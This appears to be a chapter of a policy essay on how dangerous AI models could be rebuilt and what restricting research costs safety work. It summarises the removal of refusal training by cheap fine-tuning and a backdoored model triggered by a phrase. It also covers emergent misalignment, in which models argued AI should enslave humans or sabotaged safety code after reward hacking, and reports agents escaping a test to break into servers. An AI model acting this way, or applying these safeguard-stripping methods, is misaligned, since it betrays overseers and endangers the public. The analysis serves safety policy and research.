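A further option is to hide the model's reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. The leading companies now show summaries of it or nothing. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, studied how far such defences can go. They give each answer a value, v, for how much a student would improve by training on it. A distiller who has collected a set of answers can then weight each one in proportion to

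e^(η × v)

where η sets how strongly to favour the useful ones. The company selling the teacher does the opposite. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(−λ × v), with λ as large as it can be without spoiling the product for customers.

Earlier researchers had tested defences only against distillers who gave every answer equal weight. Against the best of those defences, the weighted method raised the student's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by roughly half. Even without the weighting, students learned something from the reasoning summaries of commercial models. The experiments covered only small models and mathematics, but they suggest that any output useful enough to sell can also help train another model.

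The law offers limited protection against distillation. Sokhansanj thinks distillation is probably not theft of trade secrets, because any customer can see a model's ordinary answers. But he thinks using false accounts to get around a ban may break the US law against computer fraud. In July he added that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's complete hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. In September Anthropic reported that several companies had obtained it.

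A model can be distilled only if people can use it. The US government briefly put export controls on Claude Fable and Mythos in 2026, and Uren thinks they would have prevented distillation, but only by keeping almost everyone from using the models. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Deleting a dangerous model before release therefore prevents anyone from distilling it, but if the model has already been on sale, saved conversations with it will remain in circulation.

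### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights save a rebuilder far more than distillation does, because the rebuilder can skip pretraining entirely. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", because the developer can't delete other people's copies. The developer also loses the protections that surround a closed model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), these often include content filters and the ability to enforce usage policies.

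The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is easy to remove. This training mostly changes when the model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several early experiments. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Another team needed only about a hundred examples. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. These were models from 2023, but the practice has since spread. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have altered many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or switch off safeguards.

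*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness if the company lets customers fine-tune them. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. Restricting downloads would not have stopped them. However, a company can inspect the examples that customers upload, close their accounts or withdraw the service, and it can do none of this once the weights are public.

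Removing refusals only uncovers abilities that a model already has, and adding new ones takes more work. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They used reinforcement learning to train it on hacking challenges and on biology tasks, for which it had a web browser. The modified model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and was at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, but it also had more skill and compute than most attackers would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing open models under this kind of deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

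The experiment suggests that the starting model limits what further training can add, at least on a modest budget. Each release of a better model raises that limit. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by well under a year on most tests, so a rebuilder can often start with a model that comes close to the abilities that caused alarm the year before.

### A model that never learned the dangerous part

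A developer could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them.

Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms and approved any document with fewer than two, which was more than 90 percent of them. A small AI model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word search had caught, about 8 percent of the pretraining data.

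Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the usual formula. One server with eight H100s could do that in about 12 weeks.

O'Brien's team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on this test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that never presents the choices side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

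The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific papers, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

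But when the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models still answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the team combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. That is true of a small model answering factual questions, but less true of one that can plan experiments from what it reads.

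The team also tried teaching models false facts about biological threats. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still made them familiar with the subject.

The resistance has limits that matter for a rebuild. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A state could run a far longer one. The models were also small, handled only text and had no chat training, and the test measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make anything. Above all, filtering makes a released model a worse starting point only if its developer does it, and someone who trains a new model can leave the papers in.

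### Keeping dangerous biological data in fewer hands

If public papers can be used to undo a filter, the next step is to control the data. O'Brien's team did this on a small scale. They share the papers used in their attacks only with registered researchers, and they did not publish the documents their filter removed. They also suggest that a company could train its model without dangerous knowledge and connect it to a restricted database when a trusted user needs that knowledge. Cases of misuse have led Anthropic to a similar view, that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. In one case, a researcher used Claude to design venom-based molecules that could become painkillers or paralyse people, and no filter could determine the intended use from the requests.

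In early 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that biological data be sorted into five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. The top levels would cover data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, and approved researchers would work with that data on secure computers. The scheme looks most useful for unpublished results, since it can't do much about papers and genome sequences that people have been downloading for years.

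If a biology model's weights are public, other people can train it on data its developers left out. Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute in California, learned from the DNA of a vast range of organisms, but its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Evo 2 became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It also gained a weak ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, though none of that virus's sequences were in the new training data. Given one variant that escapes immunity and one that doesn't, it would rank them correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

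Black's and O'Brien's results differ less than they seem to. Both teams found that leaving data out of training weakens a model, and that someone who has the data can restore at least some of the lost ability. Fine-tuning may have worked faster on Evo 2 because the model had already learned how genomes work in general, and viruses share much of that with their hosts.

### Scarce knowledge and general skill

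O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for knowledge that is precise and appears in only a few documents. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got worse results, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

Withholding data is therefore most likely to work against abilities that depend on expensive experiments, such as knowing which changes make a particular virus spread more easily. Even there, it removes only part of the danger. If Anthropic is right that student models improve in biology after training on exchanges about other subjects, a model can do some of the work by reasoning, without the missing facts.

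Hacking is a much poorer candidate. Programmers need the same knowledge to repair software, so descriptions of past flaws are public. Z.ai's researchers used such records to write their own practice challenges. A program can also check whether an attack on a test system succeeded, so a model can improve by reinforcement learning without secret examples. Lying to an operator or cheating on a test takes no special data. The imaginary laboratory at the start deleted its model because the model broke into networks and lied about it, and someone rebuilding it could reproduce both faults from public material.

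## What restricting research costs safety work and oversight

A paper that explains how a model learned to lie can help developers prevent the fault, but it can also help someone reproduce it. A rule that withholds the paper from hostile or careless developers also withholds it from most of the people who might have found a fix. It can also keep regulators and the public from learning what a laboratory has built.

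### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask how much a publication gives attackers and defenders beyond what they would have had without it. Attackers gain little from a paper if they could have made the discovery themselves, or if they lack the skill or money to use it. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

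Each part of a publication helps different people. A new idea mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it. The code helps less skilled people, since experts could write it from the description, and the weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

Defenders gain if the paper warns them of a danger they had missed or helps them find a remedy. Even then, a good remedy has to exist, and people have to be able to adopt it at a reasonable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ widely on this:

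| Published knowledge | Available defence | How the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A repair, often within weeks | Automatically, over the internet |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Giving up master keys | Someone changes the locks in every building |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker | There is little to spread |
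| How to imitate a person's voice | Detection software, or not trusting voices | Phone companies monitor calls, or everyone changes their habits |

AI researchers borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments apply to AI, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

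The framework addressed models that produced convincing text, and it gives mixed answers for the dangers of 2026. A model that breaks into networks exploits software flaws, many of which defenders can repair. A model that helps someone design a virus is closer to the uranium example. A method that only makes training cheaper also seems to favour attackers, because it helps them build a model but does little to protect a hospital.

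Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument, because everyone in a field can use it. They want researchers to ask instead what they would like the whole field to do. But one laboratory can't decide for its rivals, as the publication of the Chinchilla scaling laws showed.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, are more favourable to openness. They concede that hiding a system's design makes it harder to attack. But the flaws remain, and an attacker may find them before anyone else reports them. Security researchers therefore follow the principle, set out by Auguste Kerckhoffs for military codes in 1883, that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. But they usually delay publishing a flaw. In this practice, called coordinated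 disclosure, a researcher tells the software maker privately and publishes after there has been time for a repair.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public, works for codes because the key stays secret. A training recipe has no key, and the nearest equivalent is access to chips, so Plan A can propose publishing the methods to let outsiders judge the regulators. If access to chips is not controlled, the principle is little reason to publish a recipe for a dangerous model, though it is still a good reason to let outsiders look for faults in a laboratory's safeguards.

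### Openness in the short and the long run

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) considers what happens if AI eventually becomes far more capable than people. He expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run because it lets more people use existing methods, which cost almost nothing to share, and lets researchers build on each other's work.

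In the long run, sharing code and scientific results could make the race between developers closer, leaving a careful laboratory less time for safety work. Aschenbrenner later made a similar argument for guarding secrets.

Bostrom also sees long-run benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that one small group will control the most powerful systems, and it lets people outside the leading laboratories contribute to safety. It may also speed up progress, which matters more to someone who wants people alive today to benefit than to someone who gives equal weight to all future generations.

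He therefore argues that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long run, but that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities is riskier. This distinction also makes sense for preventing a rebuild, but some research falls on both sides of it, because researchers often have to make a dangerous model to show how a model becomes dangerous.

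### Research on emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet on a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the original model never gave harmful or hostile answers, while the fine-tuned model did so about 20 percent of the time. In some answers it argued that AI should enslave humans.

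The effect seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flaws but stayed well behaved. The team also trained a version that misbehaved only when a certain phrase appeared in the question, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

Betley's team published the training data and code, and other researchers soon reproduced the effect and improved on the method. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got open-weight models to give misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Even a model with half a billion weights, small enough for a laptop, showed the effect. Making a model with generally bad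 tendencies therefore takes little computing power.

Safety researchers learned a good deal in return. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model that resembled its response to villains in its training text. The pattern could serve as a warning sign during training. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

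In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the same problem can arise naturally. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Once the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also misbehaved elsewhere. When asked to help with a piece of safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, apparently because the model no longer connected cheating with being bad.

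A developer who doesn't know about this finding could accidentally reproduce the fault when using reinforcement learning. The paper gives developers an inexpensive way to reduce it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the danger comes from a fault in the technology, researchers can fix the technology as well as defend against it.

There is no documented case of anyone using the published data to cause harm. Such a case would be hard to spot, and somebody could slip similar examples into another developer's training data. But most attackers would gain little from the method, because they want a model that follows their instructions rather than one that is hostile to everyone. They could already remove a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars or less.

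It would have been hard to decide in advance who needed this knowledge. Betley's team found the effect while studying another question, and the safety researchers they surveyed before publication mostly failed to predict it. The team didn't work for OpenAI, but changed one of its models through the company's public fine-tuning service. If such experiments had been limited to approved staff at the leading companies, someone would probably have found the effect eventually, but perhaps not before it appeared in a commercial model.

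### What evaluators may see and publish

Companies can keep their methods secret and still submit to scrutiny if they give access to a few outsiders who promise confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its compute and training, was commercially sensitive. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

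Companies keep research secret for safety or for commercial advantage, and the two reasons call for different limits. Details that would help someone rebuild a dangerous model should stay secret, but a fact that would only help a competitor may be worth publishing if the public needs it to judge a risk. In practice, the company often decides which reason applies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside a laboratory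 would take what they learned to its rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not apply to all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it reviewed and approved reports from new evaluators until they knew how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had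 removed a lot.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. The experts in RAND's study considered spying through people the most serious threat to training methods, and an evaluator who moves between laboratories could unintentionally carry an idea from one to another. But a company's secrets and the evidence about its model's risks can be the same information. If a model is dangerous because of the way its developer trained it, an evaluator can hardly explain the danger without describing the training. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

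The METR employee who writes Planned Obsolescence describes some of the results. Companies could redact whatever they chose from the information they shared for METR's Frontier Risk Report. During one exercise inside a company, only one METR employee knew what was happening, and for three weeks he had to hide its progress even from his manager. A friend of the writer compared METR's work to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

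Later agreements give evaluators more access. On 16 November OpenAI signed contracts with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can test copies of the model from different stages of it. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, try to separate secrets from bad news:

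- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
- Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

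Under these terms, readers would know that something is missing but not what it is, which is still better than a silent redaction. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Evaluators have no agreed standards yet, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both their science and their independence. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because outside scientists can't check an evaluator's work if the evidence is confidential.

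### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

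Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to a letter from the three people fired, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

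Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared, which OpenAI has not revealed. The researchers also warned that how the company talked about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, the harm extends beyond the three people who lost their jobs, since employees are often the first to notice that a company is rebuilding something it promised to abandon.

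Tighter security would probably produce more cases like this. At the third of RAND's five security levels, software logs every transfer between compartments and checks for unusual exchanges. A safety researcher who works with outside evaluators has many of these. A laboratory that adopts such rules could reduce the conflict by writing down in advance what its staff may tell evaluators and having someone outside the management chain hear disputes.

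### The published loss curves

A company can also publish its results and keep its methods secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wanted each laboratory to adopt limits based partly on loss, and not to pass each limit until the laboratory had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

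Within two days, outsiders had learned from the curve that pretraining loss was falling much faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2 percent a year and was now falling by about 14 percent. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure "great and rare transparency". On 4 December Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve.

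The measurements are limited because they come from a small set of OpenAI's own code, and because models that split text into tokens differently are hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the sudden change of slope might be an artefact, though he doubts that it is.

Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind much of the gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on loss would encourage laboratories to do more of this training, which has alignment problems of its own. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (30 November), Ivanov tested the proposed limit on open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their ability rose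 about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models, which suggests that a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. He could run the test only because OpenAI had published its proposal and other developers had published their weights.

The curves don't reveal how to train a model, so they seem much less useful to someone rebuilding a system than a training recipe. They may still show a rival who sees the loss begin to fall quickly in early 2026 that better pretraining is possible and worth looking for. This is probably a small help to most rivals, since they could already see that new models were improving.

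### Staged release, vetted access and review

In 2019 OpenAI used GPT-2 for an early test of staged release, in which a developer publishes weaker versions of a model first and watches for misuse. The company called it an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It released a model with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version in November. During those months it shared the larger models with researchers at several universities, who studied how convincing the models' text was and how extremists might use it. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

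The delay gave researchers several months to study the model, but nobody can say whether it prevented any harm. It also depended on nobody else building the model, and the two students who replicated the full version in August did so to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that computer security researchers often delay publication for only about a month. But while a few weeks are enough to prepare a defence against many software flaws, they are not enough for fake text. Staged release works best when a developer uses the time to prepare a specific defence, as Anthropic did when it gave software makers early access to its hacking model.

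Sharing with vetted researchers can last longer, but it depends on who does the vetting and how much they eventually release. In 2019 a University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that people could learn to detect it. The team published the code but for some months gave the weights of the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone. A developer might also restrict a defence because an attacker could use it. When the team used its detector to discard the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, and a propagandist with the detector could do the same. O'Brien and colleagues applied the same logic when they decided to give their biological papers only to registered researchers, but the knowledge in those papers is more dangerous and harder to defend against.

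Vetting favours people who already have a position or a good reputation. Betley's team might have passed, but a student with an odd idea might have been refused. The students who copied GPT-2 could not count on getting access, and neither could a critic of the company. An independent body could choose more fairly than the developer, but it would need enough staff to answer requests quickly.

Review before publication worked for American uranium research in 1940, when most authors wanted the same side to win the war. It worked less well for the H5N1 papers, partly because there was no system for giving the details to the people who needed them. AI companies already review their researchers' papers, but mainly for their own purposes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position,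 and that staff found it harder to publish results that made Google's models look bad. A company that reviews its own papers can therefore use the process to delay unwelcome safety findings as well as dangerous methods.

Outside reviewers would have less reason to suppress bad news. They would need to judge whole lines of research as well as single papers, since a harmless-looking paper may supply the last missing step. They would also have to decide quickly, because other groups may be months or weeks from the same result. Speed matters for safety findings too, which are most useful to developers before they start the training runs concerned.
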